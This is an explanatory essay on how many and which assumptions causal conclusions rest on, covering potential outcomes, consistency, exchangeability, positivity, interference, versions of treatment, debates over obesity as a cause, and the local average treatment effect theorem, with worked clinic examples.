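# How many assumptions should a causal conclusion rest on?

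## What does a causal conclusion assume?

Causal inference studies the effects of actions, such as whether a drug cures a disease or a job-training programme raises wages. Hospital records can show that people who took a drug recovered more often than people who did not, but they cannot show what would have happened to the same people under a different treatment. A causal conclusion is a claim about exactly that, so researchers have to combine their data with assumptions that the data do not supply. Statisticians, economists, epidemiologists and philosophers disagree about which assumptions are acceptable and how many a conclusion can rest on and still be trustworthy.

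Suppose a clinic has 100 patients with the same complaint. Fifty receive a treatment, and 30 of them recover. The other 50 go without it, and 20 recover. The recovery rates are 0.6 and 0.4, so the raw difference is 0.2. The counts alone don't establish that the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.2.

### Potential outcomes

Much of the statistical literature defines effects using potential outcomes, a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced for experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to other studies in 1974. A potential outcome is the outcome a person would have under a given treatment, whether or not they receive it. Each patient at the clinic has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect on one patient is Y(1) − Y(0). With recovery counted as 1 and continued illness as 0, the effect is 1 if the treatment causes recovery, 0 if it makes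 no difference, and −1 if it prevents recovery.

Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, compares potential outcomes to cards that nature deals face down. One card shows what happens to you if you take the treatment, the other what happens if you don't, and each turns over only if you do what it describes. Nobody can both take and not take the treatment, so one card always stays face down. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, a review of the main formal frameworks, point out that this makes causal inference a missing data problem, with at least one of the two outcomes missing for every person.

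One way to estimate a treatment's effect on a single patient is to give the treatment one week and nothing the next, then compare the outcomes. *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook (Hernán and Robins, 2020), explains that this comparison requires three assumptions. The earlier treatment must not affect the outcome in the later period, the treatment's effect must not change over time, and the outcome without treatment must not change over time. These assumptions are hard to justify for an illness that goes away on its own, and a patient who has recovered can no longer be used for the comparison.

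So researchers usually settle for the average treatment effect, the mean difference between people's outcomes with and without the treatment. It is written E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E stands for the average over the whole group. This compares everybody treated with nobody treated, whereas the raw difference compares two separate sets of people, so the two can differ. Hernán and Robins give an example in which the population is the 20 members of the Greek god Zeus's extended family and the treatment is a heart transplant. Ten would die if all had the transplant and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero, although the operation would kill six people and save six others. Yet 7 of the 13 who actually have the transplant die, against 3 of the 7 who do not, which makes the operation look harmful.

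Identification means showing that the stated assumptions, together with unlimited data, would determine the value of a causal quantity. If two different values of the effect could produce the same data under those assumptions, the assumptions do not identify it. The definition assumes unlimited data to set chance error aside. With only 100 patients, the clinic's estimate of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.1. A bigger clinic would shrink that error, but it would not reveal how any patient would have fared under the other treatment.

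### From a raw difference to an effect

In *How do causal assumptions work?*, Labrecque (2026) shows what each assumption contributes by filling in a table of potential outcomes one assumption at a time, using an imaginary prenatal programme in a group of hospitals. The same procedure works for the clinic, where four recovery rates matter: the rates with and without treatment among the 50 people who had it, and the same two rates among the 50 who did not.

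Consistency is the rule that a person's observed outcome is their outcome under the treatment they actually received. It gives two of the four rates. Thirty of the 50 treated patients recovered, so their recovery rate with treatment is 0.6. By the same rule, the untreated patients' recovery rate without treatment is 0.4.

The other two rates describe things that never happened. Exchangeability is the assumption that the treated and untreated groups would have had the same outcomes on average under the same treatment. It allows a researcher to use each group's known rate as the missing rate for the other group.

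| | Recovery rate with treatment | Recovery rate without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 treated patients | 0.6 (consistency) | 0.4 (exchangeability) |
| The 50 untreated patients | 0.6 (exchangeability) | 0.4 (consistency) |
| All 100 patients | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In symbols, with A for the treatment received and a vertical bar for "among those with", the argument takes two steps:

E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0] = E[Y(1) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=0], by consistency

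= E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], by exchangeability.

The left-hand side is the raw difference and the last line is the average treatment effect. Both equal 0.2 if the premises hold.

Exchangeability is the most doubtful assumption when doctors or patients choose the treatment. Suppose that 30 of the treated patients had a mild illness and 20 a severe one, while the untreated group had 10 mild cases and 40 severe. Suppose also that 80% of mild cases and 30% of severe cases recover, with or without treatment. Then 24 + 6 = 30 treated patients and 8 + 12 = 20 untreated patients recover. These figures match the clinic's exactly, even though the treatment has no effect.

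A researcher who has recorded severity can correct for it by comparing treated and untreated patients at the same level of severity. The difference is zero among both the mild and the severe cases, so their average, weighted by number of patients, is also zero. The assumption is now conditional exchangeability, meaning that within each level of severity, the treated and the untreated would have done equally well under the same treatment. This is weaker than the original assumption, but it can still be false because the groups may differ in something nobody recorded.

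Comparing like with like also requires positivity, which means that patients at every level of the recorded characteristics have some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. If the doctors had treated every mild case, the clinic would have no untreated mild patients and no way to estimate how they fare without treatment. Statistical software may still return an estimate when positivity fails. In one version of Labrecque's example, only tertiary hospitals, which provide specialised care, use the programme. A regression that adjusts for hospital type then gives a single estimate based entirely on tertiary hospitals, which a reader could easily mistake for the effect in all hospitals.

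These premises depend on another, no interference, which is the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Without it, the notation Y(1) has no clear meaning. If the clinic's patients have an infection and the treatment makes them less contagious, an untreated patient's prospects depend on how many others took it. Each patient then has a potential outcome for every way of distributing the treatment among 100 people, which makes 2 to the power of 100 potential outcomes instead of two. Researchers can replace no interference with an assumption about how people affect each other. *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez*, a 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reports Spiegelman's view that spillovers are no longer hard to model. Gelman adds that untangling them is an ill-posed problem, one that the data alone do not settle, and that reasonable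 prior assumptions can make it soluble.

The names of these assumptions vary, which causes confusion. In 1980 Rubin combined two assumptions, no interference and no differing versions of the treatment, into the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses "consistency" for the assumption about versions, while *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) also counts interference as a violation of consistency. It is easier to keep three assumptions separate: consistency, which links Y to Y(1) and Y(0); no differing versions of the treatment; and no interference.

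Labrecque also lists accurate measurement as an assumption. In his example, the programme lowers newborn deaths by 0.3 per 1,000 births. If the records misclassify 10 of the 50 hospitals in each group, the observed reduction falls to 0.18.

### Where the premises come from

Some of these premises are axioms, general principles of causal reasoning taken to hold in every case, whatever the clinic or the treatment. Lin separates two such logical principles from the rest of the standard model. Consistency, which philosophers call centering, implies that if a patient is in fact treated, the outcome she would have if treated is her actual outcome. Conditional excluded middle implies that either a patient would recover if treated or she would not. Neither principle states a fact about patients, but conditional excluded middle is disputed. When a patient has only an 80 per cent chance of recovering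 if treated, some philosophers deny both that she would recover and that she would not. Whether consistency is an axiom is also contested; Judea Pearl's *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* classes it as a theorem.

An auxiliary assumption is a premise about the particular case that is needed to get from the data to the conclusion. Two examples are that the clinic's patients do not infect one another and that severity is the only relevant difference between the groups. Such assumptions can be true at one clinic and false at the next, and they tend to be hard to check. Hernán and Robins explain that verifying exchangeability would require knowing how the untreated patients would have fared with the treatment, which is the information that is missing. Positivity is a partial exception, since a researcher can count the treated and untreated patients at each level of severity.

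Some assumptions fall between these because the design of a study secures them. If the clinic had drawn lots to decide who got the treatment, the belief that the groups were comparable would still be a claim about this clinic, but it would rest on a known procedure instead of an opinion about how doctors choose. Hernán and Robins write that in ideal randomised experiments the conditions for identification hold by design. Labrecque adds that trials need the same assumptions as other studies, but make it easier to persuade a reader that the assumptions hold. However, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* notes that random assignment does not guarantee consistency, in that paper's broad sense of the word. For example, drawing lots does not ensure that the clinic gave everyone the same treatment, or that patients did not infect each other.

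### Three meanings of "no side effects"

Writers often call one auxiliary assumption "no side effects", but they use the phrase for three different things, none of which concerns side effects in the ordinary medical sense. If the clinic's treatment causes nausea, and nausea slows recovery, the average treatment effect on recovery already includes that slowing.

A causal conclusion may assume that all versions of a treatment, meaning the different ways of delivering what is recorded as the same treatment, lead to the same outcome. Hernán and Robins describe two randomised trials of an operation, with identical protocols and populations. In one, the high-risk patients go to experienced surgeons, and almost nobody dies. In the other, patients go to surgeons regardless of risk, and many die. Both trials are sound, but "the effect of the operation" is not a single quantity. The problem is worse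 for conditions that are not actions, such as body weight. *Causal assumptions*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a drug and an exercise regime that may take off the same number of kilograms but leave a patient with different risks of a heart attack. Hernán and Robins do not ask for absolute precision, which is impossible. Nobody specifies whether a jogger should run clockwise or anticlockwise round the park, because experts agree that the direction is irrelevant, though they could be wrong.

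In another use, the phrase means that an assignment or instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. Economists call this assumption the exclusion restriction. An instrument is something, such as a lottery, that influences who gets treated and that researchers use to learn the treatment's effect. Suppose the clinic draws lots and sends the winners a letter offering the treatment, which they are free to decline. The assumption fails if the letter alone prompts some of them to rest more or see another doctor, even if every dose is identical.

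The phrase can also mean that an intervention changes only its target. An ideal intervention changes one variable and affects others only through that variable. Wang and colleagues explain the idea with structural equations, one for each variable in a system. In the clinic, one equation would determine who gets the treatment, and another would give recovery as a function of severity, treatment and unrecorded factors. To represent an intervention, a researcher replaces the equation for treatment with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. The assumption that the other equations stay the same is called autonomy or modularity. Wang and colleagues note that it fails when administering a treatment alters how patients behave or how the outcome is measured. If the clinic orders treatment for all 100 patients, and the nurses, now expecting success, begin to record doubtful cases as recoveries,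 then the equation for recorded recovery has changed too. A forecast for the new policy would be wrong if it were based on data gathered while doctors chose treatment case by case.

### Two positions

Researchers differ in the auxiliary assumptions they will accept. In *Causality and Statistical Learning*, Gelman (2010) gives what he calls a very rough ordering of their views. He puts the economist James Heckman at one end, because Heckman trusts causal inferences only when they rest on a model with a substantive rationale. Many statisticians and labour economists come next, accepting randomised experiments and certain natural experiments, where circumstances assign treatment almost at random. Epidemiologists are often more willing to draw causal conclusions from observational data, and people at the other end believe that a computer could discover causes from such data unaided. The ordering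 leaves open whether having fewer assumptions is a virtue in itself, and there are two broad positions on that question.

The minimal-assumptions ideal is the view that a causal conclusion should rest on as few and as weak assumptions as possible, at best on axioms alone. Each added assumption is another way for the conclusion to be wrong, so a conclusion that needs fewer is more secure, even if it is less precise and gives only a range for the effect.

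The contrary view is that all inference depends on premises drawn from its context. These are factual beliefs, specific to a field or situation, that make some data count as evidence for a claim. For example, a researcher might believe that an illness is not contagious, or that severity is what guides the doctors' choices. On this view, what matters is how well supported such premises are, and a researcher who tries to do without them is left with data that bear on no causal question.

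## Is "no side effects" an axiom, a theorem or an assumption?

Under the consistency rule, if a patient had the treatment and recovered, her outcome with the treatment is recovery. This seems to be the safest premise in the clinic's argument, but in 2009 two short papers in the journal *Epidemiology*, one by Stephen Cole and Constantine Frangakis and one by Tyler VanderWeele, treated it as an assumption that side effects can make false. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, replied in 2010 with *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*. He argued that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened under some condition) and that it holds even when treatments have side effects.

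The rule itself is short. For every person i and every treatment a,

if A_i = a, then Y_i(a) = Y_i.

Here A_i is the treatment that person i received and Y_i is the observed outcome. With two treatments, coded 1 and 0, the rule becomes Y = A·Y(1) + (1 − A)·Y(0). Both sides of the exchange use this equation but disagree about where it comes from. The answer depends on what one takes a potential outcome to be.

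### Where the rule comes from

In the 1970s, the philosopher David Lewis gave an influential account of counterfactuals based on possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might have gone. On this account, "if she had the treatment, she would recover" is true if she recovers in the worlds most like the actual one among those where she has the treatment. Suppose she did have the treatment and did recover. The actual world is then one of those where she has the treatment, and no world resembles it more closely than it resembles itself. So the actual world is the one to check, and the sentence is true because she recovers in it.

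That proof needs the strong form of the centering principle mentioned earlier, under which no other world resembles the actual world as closely as it resembles itself. If another world where she was treated could tie with the actual one, and she stayed ill there, her actual recovery would not be enough to make the sentence true. Lewis also considered a weaker principle that allows such ties.

Pearl's own account uses structural equations. Suppose the clinic's doctors treat only mild cases, so that A = 1 − S, where S is 1 for a severe illness. Mild cases always recover and severe ones recover only with the treatment, so Y is 1 if S = 0, and otherwise equals A. A patient's Y(1) is the value of Y we get by replacing the equation for A with A = 1 and solving again. A mild patient has S = 0, A = 1 and Y = 1 both before and after the replacement. A severe patient goes from A = 0 and Y = 0 to A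 = 1 and Y = 1. The general proof works like the mild case. If X already equals x, the old solution satisfies both the new equation X = x and all the unchanged equations. The system has only one solution, so setting X to x leaves every variable as it was.

The potential-outcome framework of Neyman and Rubin starts by supposing that each person has a Y(1) and a Y(0), without deriving them from worlds or equations. The notation doesn't connect Y(1) to any entry in the clinic's files, so the consistency rule has to make the connection, and it works there as an axiom. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, remarks that this is the only framework in which consistency appears as an assumption that might fail. He explains that Rubin always took the x in Y(x) to be a treatment that somebody assigns, never an event or a state. Rubin therefore needed an assumption to keep the side effects of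 assigning it from contaminating the effect of x.

Neither proof shows that real treatments lack side effects. The structural proof concerns an ideal intervention and does not cover whatever else an actual treatment does to a patient.

### The painted wall

Pearl's example of a side effect is a painted wall whose paint gives off a toxic vapour. Suppose the clinic's managers want to know whether blue walls help patients recover, so they choose half the rooms at random and paint them blue. Patients in the grey rooms recover at a rate of 0.40. The colour blue raises that rate by 0.10, but the vapour from the fresh paint lowers it by 0.15, so patients in the blue rooms recover at a rate of 0.35. The managers wrongly conclude that the colour blue harms recovery.

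According to the view Pearl was answering, consistency fails because there is no single Y(blue) for the observed outcome to equal. The recovery rate in a blue room could be 0.50 or 0.35, depending on how the room became blue.

Pearl keeps the rule and corrects the diagram. The managers reasoned from the chain painting → colour → recovery and mistakenly left out a second route, painting → vapour → recovery. If a patient's walls are already blue, setting them to blue changes neither the vapour nor her recovery, so Y(blue) = Y for her. The managers' error concerns the patients in grey rooms, who would recover at a rate of 0.50 if their walls turned blue and nothing else changed. The managers instead used 0.35, the rate in the painted rooms.

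Exchangeability fails here because the vapour, like severity in the previous section, differs between the two groups and affects recovery. The remedy is again to compare like with like, in this case rooms with equal amounts of vapour. But positivity fails as long as every blue room is freshly painted, because no blue room is free of vapour. The managers would have to wait for the paint to dry, or find rooms painted blue a year ago.

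So even with the theorem, somebody still has to assume that painting affects recovery only through colour, or else know about the vapour and deal with it. In the potential-outcome notation, this assumption is part of the symbol Y(blue), where a reader can easily miss it. In the diagram, it is a missing arrow. *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* recommends the diagram because it represents causal assumptions openly and unambiguously, which is partly right. A researcher who has drawn the vapour can ask what data would separate its effect from that of the colour, whereas one who knows only that "consistency is violated" has no obvious next step. A manager who has never thought of vapour gains much less, since her diagram shows two plausible arrows and no sign of trouble.

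### Splitting the assumption in two

VanderWeele's contribution was to separate the part of the disputed assumption that is close to a matter of logic from the part that concerns the world. The fullest statement is in VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*. They write Y(a, k) for a person's outcome if she receives treatment a by means k, where k might be the surgeon who operates. Treatment-variation irrelevance is the assumption of no differing versions, put in this notation:

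Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every person, every treatment a and any two versions k and k′.

If it holds, one can drop k, write Y(a) and state consistency as before. If it does not, one can still say that a person who received treatment a by means k has the outcome Y(a, k), which is a form of consistency.

This settles much of the argument over the wall. If fresh and old paint are two versions of blue, treatment-variation irrelevance is false and the version-specific form of consistency is true. Pearl is right that the rule linking observed to potential outcomes still holds when there are side effects, but his opponents are right that an analysis which ignores versions needs a further assumption, which can be false. Much of the dispute was about which of the two should be called "consistency". Whatever it is called, the further assumption is still needed, and the logic of counterfactuals cannot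 establish it.

A treatment's average effect can also be defined when the treatment comes in different versions. Suppose two doctors at the clinic each treated 25 of the 50 treated patients, and that 20 of the senior doctor's patients recovered against 10 of the junior doctor's. If the patients were comparable, the treatment raises the recovery rate from 0.4 to 0.8 when the senior doctor gives it and has no effect when the junior doctor does. The average effect, 0.2, is the effect of the treatment as this clinic delivers it, with each patient seeing the doctor she would see if treated. VanderWeele and Hernán define this overall effect formally and show that a researcher can identify it without knowing who treated whom, provided the treated and untreated are comparable, as they would be after a lottery. The average is often the useful number. A health service choosing between surgery and radiation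 cannot send every patient to its best surgeon, so it needs survival rates averaged over the surgeons it has.

However, the average does not transfer reliably to other clinics. A second clinic staffed only by junior doctors would get an effect of zero from the same treatment, where the first clinic measured 0.2. Researchers can count each version as a separate treatment, but they then need records of which version each patient had and enough patients for each. Without such records, they can still ask how large the differences between hidden versions would have to be to overturn the result. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question.

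Outside medicine, a treatment often has several versions because someone has merged categories. *Versions of Treatment* (Lundberg, 2019), a set of slides for a sociology reading group at Princeton, gives the example of a college degree, which covers every institution and every subject. If a study finds that degrees raise one group's earnings more than another's, that may be because the groups respond differently to the same education, or because they studied different subjects at different colleges.

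### Does obesity have an effect?

In the surgeon example, somebody decides to operate, and the versions come afterwards. But many of the causes that epidemiologists study, such as obesity, are states that people reach by several routes and that nobody assigns. Many observational studies had reported that obesity strongly raises mortality. *Does obesity shorten life?* (Hernán and Taubman, 2008) argues that these studies violate consistency, because they do not specify which interventions on body mass index (BMI) they compare, and because the means of changing BMI may matter, as with the drug and the exercise regime mentioned earlier.

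Specifying exactly how the weight changes would make the question more precise, but Hernán and Robins argue that it would then be about that diet or exercise programme and no longer about obesity. They grant that whether the way weight changes matters depends on the outcome under study. If the question is whether employers who see a photograph reject obese applicants, how the applicants became obese may not matter.

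Hernán generalised the point in his 2016 article "Does water kill?", about the London cholera epidemic of 1854, which the physician John Snow traced to the water supply. Lundberg's slides present the argument as a question that becomes more specific at each step. The first version asks whether drinking water kills, and the next asks only about fresh water. A later one asks whether a mouthful from the pump in Broad Street, taken between 31 August and 10 September, kills people who would have survived if they had used only other pumps. The final version also specifies that no rehydration treatment is started if diarrhoea begins. Hernán advises refining the question "until no meaningful vagueness remains".

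Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce objected in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016) that this advice has no natural stopping point. They note that Hernán and Taubman count an hour of strenuous daily exercise as a well-defined intervention, although running, cycling and boxing may affect mortality very differently. To know whether "running" is specific enough, one must first know whether sprinting differs from middle-distance running, and before that whether 100 metres differs from 200, and so on. A researcher who had to answer all these questions first could never ask a causal question.

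The regress is a good argument against demanding proof that the remaining vagueness is harmless. Hernán and Robins instead leave the matter to agreement among experts, as with the jogger's direction round the park. On their account, the questions stop at what the field currently believes about running. That belief is a contextual premise, because it determines whether a set of records counts as evidence about one treatment or several.

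But if expert belief can stop the regress for running, it can also do so for a state. Vandenbroucke and colleagues give the strong example of high blood pressure. It arises from various problems in the kidneys, heart and blood vessels, and doctors lower it with drugs that work in different ways. The benefit is largely the same whichever drug they use, so insisting on an exact intervention would waste time. Treatment-variation irrelevance is roughly true of blood pressure, and researchers could learn this only by comparing the drugs. Whether it is also roughly true of body weight is likewise an empirical question, and we can't answer it from the definition of a counterfactual or from the fact that obesity is a state.

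### Causes nobody can manipulate

The objectors also complained that the approach limits epidemiology to causes that people can manipulate. Heat waves kill, and mutations make bacteria resistant to drugs, whether or not anyone can prevent them. Researchers regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before statins could lower it. Similarly, variants of the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes raise the risk of breast cancer, although doctors cannot yet change them. Medical researchers try to increase the number of things they can change, and they would have no reason to try if only the things they could already change counted as causes.

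VanderWeele, Hernán and two colleagues replied that they required interventions to be well defined but had never required them to be humanly feasible. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors' Reply*, welcomed the clarification but thought it left "intervention" undefined. If an intervention is just an imagined adjustment to a variable such as exercise, they saw no reason not to imagine adjusting obesity directly. Neither adjustment guarantees a uniform outcome. They distinguished three positions. The first is that states such as obesity are not causes in their own right without a well-defined intervention. The second is that they may be causes, but researchers using current methods set them aside to work on easier cases. The third is that they are causes and need broader methods. They read some of Hernán's earlier writing as taking the first position and the 2016 letter as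 taking the second. They held the third themselves, which is close to the second. Pearce and Vandenbroucke, in *Educational note*, later proposed a classification that separates events from states, and states that can change from states that cannot.

Pearl goes further than either group. In his 2018 paper, whose title repeats Hernán and Taubman's, he holds that obesity has an effect on mortality that does not depend on how a person became obese. He writes it as P(mortality | do(obesity = x)), the probability of death if obesity were set to x. The "do" stands for a minimal intervention, one that Nature might perform by adding fat to a certain muscle while leaving diet, exercise and everything else alone. No doctor could carry it out, but people also talk sensibly about the effect of tyre pressure on a bumpy ride, even though nobody can change the pressure of a gas without also changing its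 volume, temperature or amount.

He also thinks such effects are worth knowing. Governments can restrict cigarette advertising, but no law or school programme can simply stop people smoking. Even so, the effect of smoking on cancer is more useful to know than the effect of advertising on cancer, because it is a stable biological fact that holds across cultures and helps us judge any anti-smoking policy. For example, if smoking had no effect on cancer, no tax on cigarettes would reduce cancer rates.

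Some questions really are underspecified. "Exercise at least half an hour a day", for example, covers many actions. For such a question, Pearl's framework gives a range of possible outcomes, which further assumptions can narrow to one value. This seems better than declaring the question meaningless, since a narrow range may be all that a decision requires.

The tyre comparison is weaker support than it looks. People accept "the effect of tyre pressure" because they know from physics that the force on the tyre wall depends on the pressure and hardly at all on how the air reached it. Nobody has comparable knowledge about fat. Pearl concedes that BMI is a coarse proxy and that obesity is properly a list of many characteristics. Two people with a BMI of 32 may differ in most of them, so a study that records only BMI has not recorded the variable whose effect he defines. He is right that measurement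 has no bearing on whether the effect is well defined, but it matters a great deal to whether a researcher can find out the size of the effect. Pearl adds that, under certain conditions, experiments on diet can reveal the effect of obesity itself. But these conditions require that diet affect mortality only through obesity, which is an exclusion restriction and a premise about the case like any other.

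The parties also disagree about how much the minimal intervention should hold fixed. VanderWeele later proposed that a hypothetical intervention is well defined when the state of the universe and the laws of nature together fix a unique outcome. He doubted that temperature would always qualify, because a warmer day in a town would require different winds, air pressure and weather in neighboring areas. Pearl would hold the wind and pressure fixed and change only the temperature. Both procedures give a definite answer, but to different questions. A town planning for hotter summers will mostly want to know what happens when the weather changes as a whole.

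### What applied researchers report

Most applied papers do not discuss any of this. In *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023) reviewed 79 studies that modelled the effects of treatments that vary over time, such as sedatives or fluids. Fifty-four mentioned conditional exchangeability or reported checking it, and 25 did the same for positivity. Only nine (11 per cent) mentioned consistency, and seven (9 per cent) covered all three.

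An assumption can hold even if a paper doesn't mention it. The reviewers think consistency is often plausible for treatments in intensive care, where they worry more about the other two assumptions. A dose of a sedative is much more clearly defined than a BMI. Still, the figures show that readers usually have to make the judgement about treatment versions themselves.

*Inconsistent consistency* (Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues, 2025), a review of 146 epidemiological studies that applied causal inference methods to observational data, suggests that the problem goes beyond what authors remember to mention. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (Watson, Glass and Petito, 2025) reports that 29 of these studies set out to estimate the effect of a hypothetical intervention, and only one of the 29 clearly described how anyone would intervene. By Hernán's standard, then, the other 28 left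 their question vague.

Watson and colleagues lean towards reading this as evidence that the standard does not fit the work, rather than as evidence of widespread carelessness. Human biologists ask, for example, whether low birth weight leads to inflammation in adulthood, and low birth weight may reflect poor nutrition or several generations of social exclusion, with no single intervention behind it. Watson and colleagues recommend an approach from social epidemiology that explains what exposures did in particular historical settings, and they accept that it is less precise. That is reasonable when the aim is to explain a pattern, but a health ministry could not use it to predict what a nutrition programme would achieve, because the programme is one specific way of raising birth weight and the study averages over all of them.

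### Is the stable-unit assumption necessary at all?

In 2026 the epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman told the American Causal Inference Conference that SUTVA, Rubin's combined assumption of no interference and no differing versions of a treatment, is "mostly not necessary for valid causal estimation and inference most of the time". Besides her point about modelling spillovers, she argued that real outcomes are stochastic, so a treatment determines a person's chance of recovering, not whether they recover. In *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez*, Gelman agrees with much of this but disputes her claim that adjusting for pre-treatment characteristics usually makes little difference. He accepts it for her own field but thinks it can fail in social science, where effects may vary a lot and the people studied may differ from those the results are meant to apply to.

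The point about stochastic outcomes is sound, and accepting it changes little, because an average treatment effect can just as well be a difference between average chances. Lundberg points out in slides that it even makes treatment-variation irrelevance easier to believe, since two versions then need only give a person the same chance of each outcome, not the identical outcome. But Gelman's summary gives deterministic outcomes as the second half of SUTVA, where Rubin had the absence of differing versions. Allowing stochastic outcomes does not remove Rubin's assumption, which has caused most of the trouble, because two doctors whose patients recover at 0.8 and 0.4 are as much of a problem when those figures are chances.

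Her claim holds for one question about interference and fails for another. Suppose the clinic's patients share rooms in pairs. The treatment raises a patient's own chance of recovery by 0.2, and having a treated roommate adds 0.1. If the clinic draws lots separately for each patient, the treated and the untreated are equally likely to have a treated roommate, and the difference in recovery rates between the groups is 0.2, the direct effect. If the doctors choose instead, and tend to treat roommates together, so that 80 per cent of the treated and 20 per cent of the untreated have a treated roommate, the difference becomes 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.26.

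Owusu and Avila Márquez (2026), in *Causal Identification under Interference*, show that when people affect one another in unknown ways, the standard formulas for four common methods each give a kind of average direct effect plus a bias. The methods are adjustment for recorded characteristics, instrumental variables, comparisons on either side of a cut-off, and comparisons of changes over time. In the clinic example, the direct effect is 0.2 and the bias is 0.06. A researcher who ignores interference may therefore still learn something valid about direct effects if the bias is small. But neither 0.2 nor 0.26 measures the effect of treating everybody at the clinic instead of nobody, which would raise recovery by 0.3.

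## Which assumptions stand behind one well-known causal result?

In *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, Imbens and Angrist (1994) proved a theorem about studies in which a lottery offers people a treatment they can decline. The two economists later received half of the 2021 Nobel Prize in economics for their work on such studies. Most presentations of the theorem leave some of its assumptions implicit in the notation. Lin, writing for philosophers, states eight assumptions and proves the theorem from them, so readers can see what each one contributes and what goes wrong without it.

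### A lottery that patients can ignore

Suppose a large clinic holds a lottery and sends the winners a letter offering the treatment. Sixty per cent of the winners take it, and 10 per cent of the losers get it elsewhere. Fifty per cent of the winners recover, compared with 40 per cent of the losers.

Comparing everyone who took the treatment with everyone who didn't would bring back the bias, because the patients chose for themselves. Comparing winners with losers is fair, since only chance separates them, but the resulting 0.10 is the effect of the letter rather than of the treatment, because many winners ignored the letter and some losers got the treatment without it.

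The theorem uses the lottery as an instrument for the treatment. Angrist had already done this in 1990 with the American Vietnam-era draft lottery. Officials drew a random number for each date of birth and drafted men with low numbers first. Angrist used the lottery number as an instrument for military service to estimate the effect of service on later earnings.

A(1) denotes whether a patient would take the treatment if she won the lottery, and A(0) whether she would take it if she lost, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. These are potential outcomes too, with the lottery as the cause and treatment as the effect. Together, their values divide the patients into four groups.

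| Group | If she wins | If she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Compliers | takes the treatment | does not |
| Always-takers | takes it | takes it |
| Never-takers | does not | does not |
| Defiers | does not | takes it |

We can't usually tell which group a patient belongs to. A winner who takes the treatment could be a complier or an always-taker, depending on what she would have done had she lost. But we can work out the size of each group if we assume there are no defiers. The losers who took the treatment must then be always-takers, so always-takers make up 10 per cent of the losers and, because the draw was random, about 10 per cent of all patients. Similarly, the winners who did not take it must be never-takers, who make up about 40 per cent of all patients. The remaining 50 per cent or so are compliers.

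### Deriving the formula

The clinic's records divide patients by lottery result and treatment. Suppose they give these recovery rates, which match the totals above.

| | Took the treatment | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | 0.50 (compliers and always-takers) | 0.50 (never-takers) |
| Losers | 0.50 (always-takers) | 0.39 (compliers and never-takers) |

Two of the four cells each contain only one group, and Lin's proof uses them to separate the mixtures in the other two. Among treated winners, five in six are compliers and one in six is an always-taker. Their overall recovery rate is 0.50, and the always-takers recover at 0.50, as the treated losers do, so the treated compliers must also recover at 0.50. Among untreated losers, five in nine are compliers and four in nine are never-takers. Their overall rate is 0.39, and the never-takers recover at 0.50, as the untreated winners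 do, so the untreated compliers must recover at 0.30. The treatment therefore raises the compliers' recovery rate by 0.2. Comparing all treated with all untreated patients would have given about 0.08, assuming equal numbers of winners and losers.

The original proof is shorter. By consistency, each patient's outcome is Y(0) if she goes untreated and Y(0) plus the treatment's effect on her, Y(1) − Y(0), if she takes it. Winning changes her treatment by A(1) − A(0), so it changes her outcome by that amount times the effect. Because the lottery is random, the average difference between winners and losers is

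E[Y | won] − E[Y | lost] = E[(A(1) − A(0)) × (Y(1) − Y(0))].

The factor A(1) − A(0) is 1 for compliers, 0 for always-takers and never-takers, and −1 for defiers. The right-hand side is therefore

(share of compliers × average effect on compliers) − (share of defiers × average effect on defiers).

Without defiers the second term is zero. The share of compliers is then the difference between the winners' and losers' treatment rates, and dividing by it gives the theorem:

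average effect on compliers = (0.50 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.2.

Economists call this the local average treatment effect, or LATE. It covers only the people whose treatment the instrument changes. Charles Manski and others have questioned whether that is the group policymakers need to know about. The data don't show how always-takers would fare without treatment or how never-takers would fare with it.

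### Sorting the eight assumptions

| Assumption | What it does in the proof | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | links recorded treatments and outcomes to potential ones | logic, on most accounts |
| Conditional excluded middle | puts every patient in one of the four groups | logic, though philosophers dispute it |
| Random choice | makes the patients studied representative of the population | design |
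| Random assignment | gives winners and losers the same mix of groups | design |
| No interference | leaves each patient with one set of potential outcomes | facts about the case |
| Exclusion restriction | lets the lottery affect recovery only through treatment | facts about the case |
| No defiers | removes the term with the minus sign | facts about the case |
| Some compliers | keeps the formula from dividing by zero | facts about the case, visible in the data |

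The study design guarantees random choice only if researchers sample at random from a population. Many trials recruit volunteers instead, and their estimates then apply to those volunteers. "Some compliers" is the easiest of the case-specific assumptions to check, because the gap between 60 and 10 per cent shows that the letter changed what some patients did.

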